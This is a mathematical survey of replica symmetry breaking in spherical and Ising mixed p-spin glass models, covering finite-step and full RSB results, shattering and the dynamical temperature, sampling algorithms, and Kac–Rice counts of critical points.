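Jagannath and Tobasco (2016), in *Bounding the complexity of replica symmetry breaking for spherical spin glasses*, derive a rule, valid at any temperature and with any field, for which overlaps can occur. On an interval where ξ''^(−1/2) is strictly convex, η touches ξ at no more than two points, so the overlaps there cannot form a continuous range. On an interval where ξ''^(−1/2) is concave, if η touches ξ at two points, it also touches ξ everywhere between them.

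There can be no gap between two touching points. At a touching point, η and ξ have the same slope and η'' ≥ ξ'', so φ ≤ 1/√ξ''. Suppose there were a gap. Across it φ is a straight line, and because 1/√ξ'' is concave and at least φ at both ends, it is at least φ throughout the gap. Hence η'' ≥ ξ'' there. But η and ξ have equal slopes at both ends, so η'' and ξ'' have the same integral over the gap and must be equal throughout it. Then η and ξ touch at every point of the gap, which is a contradiction.

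For the mixture of degrees 2 and 4 with a below 12/13, ξ''^(−1/2) is concave up to some t and convex beyond it. This allows a continuous range of overlaps near 0 and a gap below 1. Crisanti and Leuzzi found this combination with the replica method and named it 1-FRSB. In their diagram for the spherical 2+p model with p>3, it appears between the one-step and full-RSB phases.

In Crisanti and Leuzzi's account, one-step breaking changes to 1-FRSB when the clusters become unstable in the way single replicas do at the replicon limit. Under one-step breaking, different clusters have overlap 0, but a strong enough p=2 term makes this arrangement unstable, and the clusters form a continuous hierarchy. At zero temperature, the instability begins when the second derivative of the one-step η at 0 is smaller than that of ξ. For degrees 2 and 4, this happens at a≈0.561.

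The 2+3 model is an exception. Its ξ''^(−1/2) is convex everywhere, and Crisanti and Leuzzi found only one-step breaking at low temperatures.

Auffinger and Zhou (2022), in *The Spherical p+s Spin Glass At Zero Temperature*, proved the zero-temperature part of this picture and classified all mixtures of two terms. For ξ(t) = λt² + (1−λ)t^s with s≥4, one-step breaking gives way to 1-FRSB and then to full RSB as λ increases. Full RSB begins at

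λ = s²(s−1)/((s−2)(s²+s+6)),

which equals 12/13 for s=4, in agreement with the concavity test. For s=3 the formula gives λ=1, so the full-RSB phase disappears.

If both degrees are at least 3, the form of symmetry breaking depends on how far apart the degrees are. With degrees 4 and 18, every mixture has one-step breaking. With degrees 4 and 28, a range of mixtures has two-step breaking, and with degrees 4 and 38, some mixtures also have a continuous range of overlaps away from zero.

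### Two steps, three steps and more

Before 2018, the only forms that people expected to find in natural models were replica symmetry, one-step breaking and full RSB, according to Auffinger and Zeng. Crisanti and Leuzzi had proposed two-step spherical phases at positive temperature, and these were the subject of a long debate. Auffinger and Zeng gave the first rigorous examples, at zero temperature. One of them is

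ξ(t) = (5/7)t³ + (2/7)t¹⁶,

whose overlaps are 0, about 0.745, and 1. The near-maximal points form clusters, and the clusters form groups. Two clusters in the same group have overlap 0.745, while clusters in different groups are nearly orthogonal. This extra level hardly changes the energy. The best one-step value is about 2.0000 and the two-step value is about 1.9998. At a low temperature T, only about 0.1T of all pairs have the intermediate overlap, compared with about 1.2T at overlap 0.

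Antonio Auffinger and Gérard Ben Arous divided mixtures into two classes, according to whether local minima near the ground state are exponentially more numerous than saddle points on average, and asked whether one of these classes coincides with one-step breaking. Auffinger and Zeng's examples show that neither class does. With degrees 3 and 16, a weight of 2/7 on the higher degree puts the mixture in one class and a weight of 1/6 puts it in the other, but both mixtures have two-step breaking, so the average counts of critical points do not determine the number of steps.

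Zhou (2023), in *The Spherical Mixed p-Spin Glass At Zero Temperature*, bounds the number of steps by the number of terms. With n terms, the zero-temperature Parisi measure has at most n+1 isolated overlap values, counting 0 and 1, possibly with continuous ranges between some of them. Zhou also gives an exact three-step example,

ξ(t) = 0.88t⁴ + 0.1118t²⁸ + 0.0082t⁸⁴.

A very small change to the mixture can change the form of symmetry breaking. Moving 0.001 of the weight from degree 28 to degree 84 turns the isolated intermediate overlaps into two separate continuous ranges, roughly 0.935 to 0.94 and 0.96 to 0.97. Differences this small would be very hard to detect by sampling at any realistic N.

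Nobody has constructed a spherical model of this kind with exactly k steps for arbitrary k. Michel Talagrand came close by constructing models with any chosen number of well-separated ranges of overlap, but his proof does not show that each range contains only one value.

### Comparison with ±1 spins

*The SK model is Full-step Replica Symmetry Breaking at zero temperature* (Auffinger, Chen and Zeng, 2017) proves that, for ±1 spins, the zero-temperature Parisi measure of every mixed model has infinitely many overlap values, which rules out finite-step breaking at zero temperature. In the pure spherical models, by contrast, the measure still has only two overlap values at zero temperature.

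*Replica symmetry breaking at arbitrary depth* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) constructs mixtures of even degrees with exactly k-step breaking at positive temperature for every k≥1. The construction starts with a replica-symmetric model and adds terms λt^p of higher and higher degree. If p is very large, t^p is negligible except very close to t=1 (0.9^200 is less than 10^(−9)), so the new term barely changes the existing overlaps.

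With β absorbed into ξ, the new step appears when λ exceeds about 2s, where s is the model's entropy per spin before the new term is added. A rough calculation gives the same threshold. About e^(sN) configurations dominate the Gibbs measure, and the new term adds a nearly independent Gaussian height of variance λN to each. The annealed calculation relies on configurations where this added height is λN, but the largest of e^(sN) such heights is only about √(2sλ)·N. The two are equal at λ=2s, and above that value a few small clusters dominate. Two samples from the same cluster have an overlap near 1. Aronow and Lopatto prove that the number of steps increases by exactly one, and then repeat the construction. The rough calculation counts configurations, so it does not carry over directly to the sphere, where a finite entropy per spin does not correspond to a finite number of points.

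The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has full RSB at every temperature below the transition. Physicists had long predicted this, but until 2026 it had been proved only for temperatures just below the transition at T=1. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that for every β>1 without a field, the overlaps fill an interval from 0 to some q_β, with a smooth density and a point mass at q_β.

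The hard part was to rule out gaps in the support of the Parisi measure. Lopatto uses a function Γ(s), the average squared magnetisation of a spin at overlap level s. At every overlap in the support, Γ(s)=s, so the average slope of Γ across a gap must be exactly 1. Lopatto shows that on any gap starting above 0 the slope first falls and then rises (either part may be missing), so it is largest at an endpoint. The slope is at most 1 at every overlap in the support, including the endpoints, so its average across the gap would be less than 1, a contradiction. A simpler argument rules out a gap that starts at 0. In spherical models the counterpart of Γ is explicit, and the concavity of ξ''^(−1/2) is enough to exclude gaps. For ±1 spins, Γ depends on the solution of a partial differential equation, so its slope is much harder to control.

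*FRSB in the SK spin glass* (H.-B. Chen, 2026) used Lopatto's theorem to show that at zero temperature the overlaps fill the interval from 0 to 1. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (Lopatto, 2026) then extended the result to positive fields. Whenever replica symmetry fails in a positive field, the overlaps fill an interval that starts above 0, with a point mass at each endpoint. Lopatto found the inequalities for this proof through a very large number of numerical experiments run by language models.

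| Result | Sphere | ±1 spins |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two or three steps | proved at zero temperature | proved at positive temperature |
| Exactly k steps for every k | open | proved at positive temperature |
| Full RSB throughout the low-temperature phase | proved without a field when ξ''^(−1/2) is concave, except for p=2 | proved for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model |
| Infinitely many overlap values at zero temperature in every mixed model | false | proved |

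Full RSB also differs between the two models at low temperature. In the spherical model with a=0.95, the fraction of pairs with an overlap below the largest value shrinks to zero as about 0.15T. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, physicists' calculations suggest that this fraction approaches about 0.55 as the temperature goes to zero, and Lopatto proves that it is less than 0.586 at every temperature.

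## When the replica-symmetric free energy is right but the Gibbs measure is in pieces

For p=3, the replica-symmetric free energy is exact down to T≈0.829, and two samples drawn above that temperature have an overlap near 0. This is consistent with a Gibbs measure that forms a single connected mass, but also with one made up of a huge number of small, nearly orthogonal clusters. With M clusters of equal weight, two samples share a cluster with probability 1/M. If M grows exponentially with N, this probability vanishes, and the overlap distribution is the same as if there were no clusters.

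For p=3 and temperatures between T≈0.829 and T≈0.866, physicists predict that the replica-symmetric free energy is correct even though the Gibbs measure is split into clusters. At T=0.85 and N=10,000, the calculation below gives about 4×10^37 clusters, so it would take nearly 10^19 samples before two were likely to come from the same cluster.

### The surroundings of a single sample

One can draw a single sample x₀ and ask how much of the Gibbs measure lies at overlap q with it, instead of comparing independent samples. The exponential growth rate of this mass, as a function of q, is the Franz–Parisi potential up to a constant.

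The difficulty is that x₀ depends on H. *Shattering in Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2023) reverses the order, choosing x₀ uniformly and then drawing H with its probability reweighted by exp(βH(x₀)). Because H is Gaussian, this reweighting adds βN·ξ(R(x,x₀)) to H(x), which is a bump centred on x₀. Reversing the order multiplies the probability of each H by Z/E[Z], which is neither exponentially large nor exponentially small as long as the annealed free energy is correct. Anything exponentially unlikely in the reversed order is therefore exponentially unlikely in the original order.

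At overlap q, the bump multiplies exp(βH) by exp(Nβ²ξ(q)). The points at that overlap form a smaller sphere with a spherical spin glass of its own, and the replica-symmetric formula bounds its free energy from above for any assumed overlap. Since x₀ is an ordinary sample, the natural assumption is that points in its cluster have the same overlap q with each other as with x₀. The terms then combine to

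(1/N) log(Gibbs mass at overlap q from x₀) ≤ ½f(q), with f(s) = β²ξ(s) + log(1−s) + s,

for large N. This is the same f as in the exact criterion for replica symmetry. When f is negative everywhere except at 0, nearly all the Gibbs measure is orthogonal to x₀.

But f can be negative and still have a second local maximum at some q > 0. In the pure models the bound is an equality there, so a small amount of mass gathers at overlap q, with less at slightly smaller overlaps. This mass forms the cluster around x₀ and is about exp(−N|f(q)|/2). Since every typical sample has similar surroundings, there must be about exp(N|f(q)|/2) clusters.

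### The dynamical temperature

Setting f'(q)=0 gives

β²ξ'(q) = q/(1−q).

The equation for a nonzero replica-symmetric solution has (1−q)² in the denominator instead, because there q is the overlap of every pair of samples, not just of pairs within a cluster. For a pure model, the new equation becomes T² = p·q^(p−2)·(1−q). The right-hand side is largest at q = (p−2)/(p−1), so nonzero solutions exist only up to the dynamical temperature

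T_d = √(p(p−2)^(p−2)/(p−1)^(p−1)).

For p=3 the equation is T² = 3q(1−q), which gives T_d = √3/2 ≈ 0.866, where q=½. Below T_d there are two solutions, and the larger one is the local maximum of f. As T falls from 0.866 to 0.829, the overlap within a cluster rises from 0.5 to about 0.645, and the growth rate of the number of clusters falls from 0.0132 to 0. At T ≈ 0.829 two samples start to have a real chance of sharing a cluster, and replica symmetry breaks. The gap between the dynamical and static temperatures widens with p. They are 0.770 and 0.711 for p=4, and 0.658 and 0.543 for p=10.

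Andrea Crisanti, Heinz Horner and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found this temperature in 1993 by studying Langevin dynamics. This process moves a point on the sphere up the gradient of βH while adding random noise, and it leaves the Gibbs measure unchanged. Start it from a sample and let C(t) be the overlap between the starting point and the position at time t. For large N, in suitable units of time,

C'(t) = −C(t) − β² ∫_0^t ξ'(C(t−s)) C'(s) ds.

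If C(t) settles at some value q, nearly all of its decrease from 1 to q happens at small s, where C(t−s) in the integral is close to q. The right-hand side then tends to −q + β²ξ'(q)(1−q), and setting this to zero gives the same equation as before. Above T_d, the overlap with the starting point decays to zero. Below T_d, it stops at the larger solution, so the process never gets far from where it began. Dembo and Subag (2025) proved in *Dynamics for spherical spin glasses* that the dynamics follows the physicists' equations when it starts from a Gibbs sample. Their theorem covers times that do not grow with N, so it does not show how long the process stays trapped.

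### What is proved about shattering

A Gibbs measure is shattered if it divides into exponentially many well-separated clusters that each have exponentially small mass. Researchers differ on how much of the measure the clusters must cover.

*Shattering Versus Metastability in Spin Glasses* (Ben Arous and Jagannath, 2021) gave the first proof of shattering for these models, covering p≥4 at temperatures just above the static transition. The clusters are thin bands around critical points of H, and together they have the same limiting free energy as the whole sphere. This is a weak form of coverage because bands with a total mass of only e^(−√N) would satisfy it, and at N=10,000 a sample would then almost never fall in one.

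El Alaoui and colleagues proved a stronger version for sufficiently large p and all β between a constant C, independent of p, and the static transition. Their clusters cover all but an exponentially small part of the measure. The clusters have diameters of order 1/√(βp) and the distances between them are of order 1/√p, so for large β the gaps are much wider than the clusters. A bottleneck of exponentially small mass surrounds each cluster, so Langevin dynamics started from a sample stays close to its starting point for a time exponential in N. The equation for C(t) alone could not show this.

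Two later papers provide the evidence for p=3. *On the Discontinuous Breaking of Replica Symmetry and Shattering in Mean-Field Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, El Alaoui and Sellke, 2025) defines shattering by the shape of the Franz–Parisi potential, which must be highest at q=0 but increase again on some interval further out. The paper proves that shattering occurs just above the static temperature whenever the overlap jumps at the transition and the replicon condition at q=0 still holds strictly, as in every pure model with p≥3. Shattering in this sense implies exponentially slow mixing but does not by itself provide a full division into clusters.

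They show that the converse of their theorem is false by constructing a spherical mixture that shatters even though its overlap later moves away from zero continuously. A smooth static transition therefore doesn't rule out an earlier shattered phase.

In *Non-Shattering at and Above the Dynamical Temperature*, Kim (2026) proved that the p=3 model is not shattered in Ben Arous and Jagannath's sense at any T ≥ √3/2. The proof considers bands of points that have overlap r with a critical point. If r ≤ 1/√2, two bands can be disjoint only if their centres have a negative overlap. At most N+1 points can all have negative overlaps with one another, so there are at most N+1 disjoint bands, far too few for shattering. If r > 1/√2, Kim counts the critical points and shows that all the bands together have too little mass. For p ≥ 4, the two arguments leave a range of r uncovered, and Kim covers this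 range only at higher temperatures, T ≥ 1.20.

For p=3, shattering in one sense occurs just above 0.829, and shattering in a different sense is absent at and above 0.866. Nobody has proved that the shattered phase fills the whole interval between these values.

### Traps that hold almost no mass

Langevin dynamics can also get stuck at temperatures above T_d from some starting points. Ben Arous and Jagannath proved that for p≥4, exponentially many bands trap the dynamics for an exponentially long time up to a higher temperature, which Barrat, Burioni and Mézard first identified. The formula for this higher temperature gives about 1.119 for p=3. In the physicists' picture, these traps together hold an exponentially small part of the Gibbs measure until the temperature falls to T_d, so a random starting point should almost always avoid them.

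Trapping and shattering arise from different critical points of H. The highest critical points are the rarest, but their bands persist to the highest temperatures, so they determine the temperature at which trapping begins. Shattering at T_d involves lower critical points, which are less stable but numerous enough for their bands to make up the bulk of the measure.

Standard proofs that a Markov chain mixes quickly cover every starting point, so if the formula is right for p=3, they cannot work below 1.119. An algorithm that chooses its starting point well may still succeed there.

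### How far sampling algorithms get

Huang, Montanari and Pham (2026; first version 2024), in *Sampling from Spherical Spin Glasses in Total Variation via Algorithmic Stochastic Localization*, simulate a noisy signal instead of running a Markov chain on H directly. The signal is y_t = tσ + B_t, where σ is an unknown sample from the Gibbs measure and B_t is Brownian motion. As t grows, y_t/t converges to σ. They can simulate the signal without knowing σ because its drift at each moment is the mean of the Gibbs measure reweighted by exp(y_t·x). The algorithm estimates this mean with a message-passing iteration, followed by gradient ascent and a small correction.

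The sampling algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its output distribution converges to the Gibbs measure in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions tends to zero. The guarantee requires β²ξ''(s) < 1/(1−s)² for every s, which is the earlier sufficient condition for replica symmetry. For p=3 this means T > 0.943.

The reweighting adds a linear term ts to the mixture, so the equation for the overlap becomes β²ξ'(q)+t = q/(1−q), or −f'(q) = t. The condition guarantees that f' is strictly decreasing, so this equation has a single solution for every t.

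At T=0.9, for example, there are three solutions when t is between about 0.068 and 0.103. The message-passing iteration starts from q=0 and stops at the smallest, but for part of that range the largest gives the true mean. The original measure is not shattered at this temperature, yet the algorithm has to pass through reweighted measures that are harder than the original. Huang, Montanari and Pham prove that for such models the message-passing estimate fails over a range of t, even if the signal also includes noisy observations of products of coordinates.

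In *Weak Poincaré Inequalities, Simulated Annealing, and Sampling from Spherical Spin Glasses*, Huang, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) reached the same threshold with a more familiar method. They run Langevin dynamics from a uniformly random point while slowly lowering the temperature. Each stage starts close to its target distribution, so the dynamics never have to escape from a rare trap. This was the first proof that a Markov chain can sample these models at temperatures where some starting points trap it. Whether annealing works down to T_d remains open.

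The last three thresholds for p=3 all come from the shape of f.

| Temperature for p=3 | Shape of f above it | What changes below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.119 | concave | some starting points trap Langevin dynamics (proved for p≥4) |
| 0.943 | concave | the proofs for stochastic localization and annealing stop |
| 0.866 | decreasing | shattering and slow dynamics from typical starting points (predicted) |
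| 0.829 | negative for s > 0 | replica symmetry fails (proved) |

Since f and f' are both zero at s=0, a concave f is decreasing, and a decreasing f is negative. This orders the three temperatures for every pure model with p≥3. Huang, Montanari and Pham also show that the stochastic localization temperature is at most 2/√e ≈ 1.21 times T_d for every p.

Below T_d, there is evidence that sampling is hard for other algorithms as well as local dynamics. El Alaoui and colleagues show that when their form of shattering holds, a tiny random change to H moves the Gibbs measure by a non-negligible distance, because different clusters gain and lose weight. An algorithm is stable if small changes to H hardly affect its output. The output of a stable algorithm therefore cannot change as much as the Gibbs measure does, so the algorithm cannot sample correctly. Their theorem doesn't exclude unstable algorithms,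 but researchers expect all efficient algorithms to fail.

### Estimating Z without being able to sample

Replica symmetry describes typical pairs of samples and does not guarantee that a landscape is easy. Even a very accurate value of Z wouldn't guarantee this. Bencs, Liu and Regts (2025), in *On Zeros and Algorithms for Disordered Systems*, estimate Z itself, not just its exponential growth rate, to within any chosen factor. They expand log Z as a power series in β and keep a number of terms proportional to log N, which takes time N^(O(log N)), slightly more than polynomial. For pure models with p≥3, the method works wherever comparing E[Z²] with (E[Z])² proves the annealed free energy correct.

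For p=3, the method works only down to T≈1.01, well above T_d. For large p, it works far into the predicted shattered phase. At p=100, T_d is about 0.611, but the method works down to about 0.545, and replica symmetry lasts until about 0.396. Between 0.611 and 0.545, the method therefore computes Z almost exactly, although no known efficient algorithm can draw a sample. The usual way to turn estimates of Z into samples also needs estimates for models with external fields, which the method does not provide.

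## Replica symmetry at zero temperature and the number of critical points

In the p=3 model, replica symmetry can hold at temperatures where Langevin dynamics is predicted to get trapped. But if the replica-symmetric solution is strictly stable at zero temperature, H has exactly one maximum and one minimum on the sphere, and no other critical point that could stall an ascent.

### The stability condition becomes exact

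With a field h, the replica-symmetric solution at low temperature has 1−q ≈ u/β with u = 1/√(ξ'(1)+h²). Putting this into the replicon condition and letting β grow gives

ξ''(1) ≤ ξ'(1) + h².

At positive temperature a solution can pass the replicon test and still lose to a distant one. This cannot happen at zero temperature. In the formula for E*, replica symmetry corresponds to the flat curve φ = u. Suppose φ is flat up to some point s and then slopes down at a small rate ε. The value of the formula changes by

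½ε[½(1−s)²(ξ'(1)+h²) − ∫_s^1 (t−s)ξ''(t) dt].

Since ξ'' never decreases, the integral is at most ½(1−s)²ξ''(1). If the stability condition holds, no such bend lowers the value, and because the formula is convex in φ, no other curve does either. If the condition fails, a bend close to s=1 lowers it. This local condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for replica symmetry at zero temperature, as Chen and Sen proved.

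### Trivialisation

Belius, Černý and colleagues proved in *Triviality of the geometry of mixed p-spin spherical Hamiltonians with external field* (2021) that if the inequality is strict, the probability that H has only one maximum and one minimum tends to 1 as N grows. Yan Fyodorov and Pierre Le Doussal had found this effect for p=2, and Fyodorov extended it to pure models with a random field. The 2021 theorem covers every mixture, with a fixed or a random field.

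For p=3 the condition is 6 < 3+h², so the threshold is h=√3≈1.732. For smaller h, Belius and colleagues calculate how fast the average number of critical points grows with N.

| Field h (p=3) | Growth rate of the average number | exp(N × rate) at N=1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | about 10^150 |
| 1 | 0.180 | about 10^78 |
| 1.5 | 0.0188 | about 10^8 |
| 1.7 | 0.0003 | 1.4 |
| above 1.732 | 0 | exactly two critical points |

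The rate vanishes so smoothly at the threshold that even at N=1,000 the exponential growth at h=1.7 would be invisible.

Above the threshold, the maximum has height N√(ξ'(1)+h²) and overlap h/√(ξ'(1)+h²) with the direction of the field. For p=3 and h=2, the height is 2.646N and the overlap is 0.756. The maximum is also very flat, since the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives along the sphere) is about −0.015. This eigenvalue tends to zero as h falls to √3.

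Sellke and Huang (2023), in *Strong Topological Trivialization of Multi-Species Spherical Spin Glasses*, show that for mixtures satisfying a mild non-degeneracy condition, every point with a small enough gradient lies close to one of the two critical points. This rules out large regions where the gradient is tiny but not zero, which could slow an algorithm down even in a landscape with only two critical points. Langevin dynamics at low temperature therefore mixes in a time of order log N from any starting point. They also show that exponentially many well-separated points with a very small gradient exist on the other side of the threshold. This stronger form of trivialisation therefore begins exactly where replica symmetry at zero temperature becomes strictly stable.

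### Counting zeros of the gradient

These results come from the Kac–Rice formula, which counts the zeros of a random function. If a smooth function g on a line crosses zero with slope s, then |g| is below a small ε on an interval of length 2ε/|s|. Multiplying this length by |s|/(2ε) gives 1, so each zero is counted once. For critical points on the sphere, the gradient replaces g and the absolute determinant of the Hessian replaces |s|.

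Without a field, all points on the sphere are statistically equivalent, and the gradient at a point is independent of the Hessian there. The average number of critical points is then the product of three factors: the area of the sphere, the probability density of the gradient at zero, and the average absolute value of the Hessian's determinant.

The gradient has N−1 independent Gaussian components with variance ξ'(1), so the first two factors together grow like (e/ξ'(1))^(N/2). The Hessian is a random symmetric matrix minus r times the identity, where r = x·∇H/N is the rate at which H grows as one moves straight outwards from the sphere. The subtraction appears because the sphere curves inwards. For large N, the eigenvalues of the random matrix fill the interval from −2√ξ''(1) to 2√ξ''(1) with a semicircular density. If r lies inside that interval, averaging log|λ−r| over the semicircle gives

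(1/N) log|det Hessian| ≈ ½ log ξ''(1) − ½ + r²/(4ξ''(1)).

Finally, r is Gaussian with variance (ξ'(1)+ξ''(1))/N. Adding the exponents and writing ξ' and ξ'' for the values at 1, one finds that the average number of critical points with a given r grows at the rate

½ log(ξ''/ξ') − r²(ξ''−ξ')/(4ξ''(ξ'+ξ'')).

A Gaussian random field replaces ξ' with ξ'+h². If ξ'' is larger than ξ'+h², the rate is highest at r=0, where it is positive, and the most common critical points are saddles with as many upward directions as downward ones. If ξ'' is smaller, the r² term changes sign, and the rate increases with |r| until r leaves the semicircle. Outside the semicircle, the determinant has a different formula, and the rate reaches its highest value, zero, at two opposite values of r. The Hessian eigenvalues are all negative at one of these values and all positive at the other, so they correspond to the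 maximum and the minimum. The change between these two cases therefore happens at the same threshold as in the replica calculation.

An exponential growth rate of zero would still allow, say, N² critical points. Belius and colleagues calculate the remaining factors and show that the average number tends to 2. Every smooth function on the sphere has at least a maximum and a minimum, so the probability of more than two critical points tends to zero.

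The method works directly only for isolated critical points. *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model* (2026) studies the number of critical points for coefficients that need not be Gaussian, and notes that H may have non-isolated critical points when the coefficients are discrete.

### The boundary case p=2

For p=2 without a field, ξ''(1) = ξ'(1) = 2 and the condition holds as an equality. Replica symmetry is exact, but H has 2N critical points instead of two. These are the eigenvectors of the random matrix, each with either sign. At the i-th eigenvector, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2(λ_j−λ_i) for j≠i, so only the top eigenvector has no upward direction. An ascent that avoids the saddles therefore reaches the global maximum, although the direction towards the second eigenvector is almost flat there, with an eigenvalue of order N^(−2/3).

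A field removes critical points in pairs. If h_i is the component of the field along the i-th eigenvector, setting the gradient to zero gives y_i = h_i/(2(z−λ_i)) for some number z, and the constraint on the length of x becomes

Σ h_i²/(4(z−λ_i)²) = N.

Between two neighbouring eigenvalues, the left-hand side is a U-shaped function of z that goes to infinity at both ends. If the bottom of the U is below N, there are two solutions, and if the field lifts it above N, there are none. There is always one solution above the largest eigenvalue and one below the smallest, and these two give the maximum and the minimum.

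In the middle of the spectrum the eigenvalues are about 1/N apart, so a field h of order N^(−1/2) is enough to remove many pairs of critical points. Near the edges the gaps are of order N^(−2/3), and the last pairs remain until h is of order N^(−1/6). Fyodorov and Le Doussal had predicted these two regimes. By their formula, a field of 0.02 at N=10,000 reduces the average number of critical points from 20,000 to about 9,800.

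Mehta, Hauenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 2-Spin Spherical Model*, confirmed both regimes numerically, with up to 100,000 random draws at each size. They turned the equations into an eigenvalue problem for a non-symmetric matrix, whose real eigenvalues correspond to the critical points. The equations always have 2N solutions, counting complex ones, and as the field grows, real solutions become complex in pairs.

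### Maxima and saddles in the pure models

For a pure model, moving outwards multiplies H by a power of the radius, so r = pE at a point of height NE. The growth rate from the Kac–Rice formula then becomes

Θ(E) = ½ log(p−1) − (p−2)E²/(4(p−1)).

This function is the complexity, which Auffinger and colleagues derived from an identity that holds exactly at every N. The average of |det Hessian| involves the product of |λ_i−r| over the eigenvalues of an (N−1)×(N−1) matrix. The same product appears in the joint density of the eigenvalues of an N×N matrix if one treats r, suitably scaled, as the extra eigenvalue. One can therefore count critical points with k upward directions by averaging a function of the (k+1)-th largest eigenvalue. For p=2 the identity gives exactly two critical points for each k from 0 to N−1, which is the correct number.

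For p=3 and N=100, their more precise formula gives an average of about 3.6×10^16 critical points. Nearly all are saddles close to height zero. To find the maxima, one has to look at heights where the semicircle lies entirely below zero. This requires pE > 2√(p(p−1)), or

E > E_∞ = 2√((p−1)/p).

Below E_∞, a positive fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues is positive. Auffinger and colleagues prove that the probability of finding a local maximum there, or a saddle with any fixed number of upward directions, is at most about e^(−cN²). Above E_∞, the complexity acquires another negative term,

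−I(E), with I(E) = (2/E_∞²) ∫ √(z²−E_∞²) dz,

where the integral runs from E_∞ to E. A critical point with k upward directions must have k eigenvalues outside the semicircle, and the cost rises to (k+1)·I(E). The number of such points therefore reaches zero growth at a height E_k that falls as k increases. For p=3 the heights are as follows.

| Height (p=3) | Value | Critical points just below it |
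|---|---|---|
| E_0 | 1.6570 | maxima only |
| E_1 | 1.6529 | maxima and saddles with one upward direction |
| E_2 | 1.6503 | also saddles with two upward directions |
| E_∞ | 1.6330 | saddles with a number of upward directions proportional to N |

With high probability there are no critical points above E_0. Between E_1 and E_0 there are only maxima. The lowest point on the best path from one maximum to another is a saddle with one upward direction, which can't lie between E_1 and E_0, so a path from the highest point to any other maximum has to descend by at least about 0.004N.

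The maxima are rare compared with the saddles. Their average number grows at the rate ½ log(p−1) − (p−2)/p, which is only 0.0132 for p=3, and nearly all of them are close to E_∞. A short calculation shows that the predicted number of clusters at the dynamical temperature T_d grows at the same rate for every p≥3. This agreement supports the picture that each cluster surrounds a critical point, and that the clusters that form at T_d surround the maxima near E_∞.

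The value E_0≈1.657 equals the E* from Parisi's formula. Just below E_0, the number of critical points grows by a factor of e^(0.625) for each unit of H, and 0.625 is also the slope c of the optimal φ in the one-step solution. The critical-point calculation uses neither replicas nor overlaps between samples.

### Average counts and typical counts

The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of critical points over all random functions H. If the average number above some height tends to zero, then with high probability there are none above it, so E* cannot exceed E_0. The converse does not automatically hold because, as *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape* (2024) explains, exponentially rare landscapes with atypically many stationary points can dominate the average.

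Rare draws in which the random field is unusually short can raise the average number of critical points. For example, with p=3 and h=1.5, the average grows exponentially at rate 0.019 for a field of fixed length, but at rate 0.067 if the field's components are independent Gaussians with the same variance. Even for a fixed field, the average is misleading. Belius and colleagues cite a replica calculation for pure models in which the typical count below the threshold also grows exponentially, but more slowly than the average.

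Without a field, the average is reliable in the pure models. Subag (2015), in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models*, proved this by also calculating the average of the squared count, which is the average number of ordered pairs of critical points. Group the pairs by their overlap R. Compared with R=0, the number of pairs changes by a factor of

√((1−R²)/(1−R^(2p−2)))

for each dimension. The numerator comes from the smaller volume available at overlap R. The denominator appears because the gradients at two nearby points are correlated, so if one vanishes, the other is more likely to vanish as well. For p=3 the factor simplifies to 1/√(1+R²), which favours R=0. The correlation between the two heights has the opposite effect, because a high point makes other high points nearby more likely.

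Subag shows that R=0 wins at all heights below

√(2(p−1) log(p−1)/(p−2)),

which is 1.665 for p=3, barely above E_0. Since H is nearly independent at two orthogonal points, the average squared count is then close to the square of the average count. For any height between E_∞ and E_0, their ratio tends to 1, so the actual number of critical points above that height, divided by its average, also tends to 1. This proves E* = E_0 for every p≥3 without Parisi's formula. Auffinger (2020), in *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, proved that the growth rates also agree for saddles with any fixed number of upward directions.

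In the pure models, if one fixes a critical point and counts others at a given overlap with it, the average count still grows at the same rate as the typical count. According to *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape*, this is generally no longer true if one fixes two critical points and counts a third.

### Why mixed models need their own overlap matrix

In a mixed model, H does not scale as a single power of the radius, so E no longer determines r. Rare landscapes can then have combinations of E and r that a typical landscape does not. Subag describes a class of mixtures, identified by Auffinger and Ben Arous, in which the average number of critical points above certain heights is exponentially large, although the probability that any exist tends to zero.

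The full-RSB mixture ξ(t) = 0.95t² + 0.05t⁴ shows how this can happen. Its maximum is E* ≈ 1.44785. The average number of local maxima keeps growing with N up to a height of about 1.44791, and the average number of saddles up to about 1.44797. These heights are very close, but the averages can't describe a typical landscape, because the highest critical point of a smooth function on a sphere is always a maximum.

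For one-step models, a more careful average is enough. Subag reports that Huang and Sellke used Parisi's formula to calculate r at the highest points, then counted only critical points with that height and that r. The average of this count has growth rate zero, and a modified second-moment argument proves that such points exist.

For other mixtures, one has to average the logarithm of the number of critical points. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan (2022), in *How to count in hierarchical landscapes*, do this with the replica trick. They apply the Kac–Rice formula to n critical points of the same H and let n go to zero. The calculation again produces a matrix of overlaps, now between critical points, and two further matrices that come from requiring the gradients to vanish. They assume all three have Parisi's block structure.

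If the Gibbs measure has k-step replica symmetry breaking at low temperature, describing the highest critical points takes only k−1 steps. The largest overlap in the Gibbs measure is between two samples from the same cluster, but at zero temperature the cluster shrinks to a single critical point, and that level disappears. In a one-step model, all pairs of different critical points near the top therefore have the same overlap, so the replica-symmetric ansatz is correct for these critical points even though it fails for samples from the Gibbs measure. This is also why the average number of critical points is a reliable guide to the typical number near the top of the pure models.

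Kent-Dobias and Kurchan solve the equations numerically for

ξ(t) = t³ + t¹⁶/16,

a model with two-step breaking and a maximum of about 1.82095. At most heights, the most common critical points have equal overlaps, and one-step breaking appears among them only above about 1.8015. Among saddles with unusually many upward directions it appears much lower down, from about 1.253. Saddles outnumber maxima until within about 0.00004 of the top. In models with full RSB, they find that saddles outnumber maxima at every height below E*.

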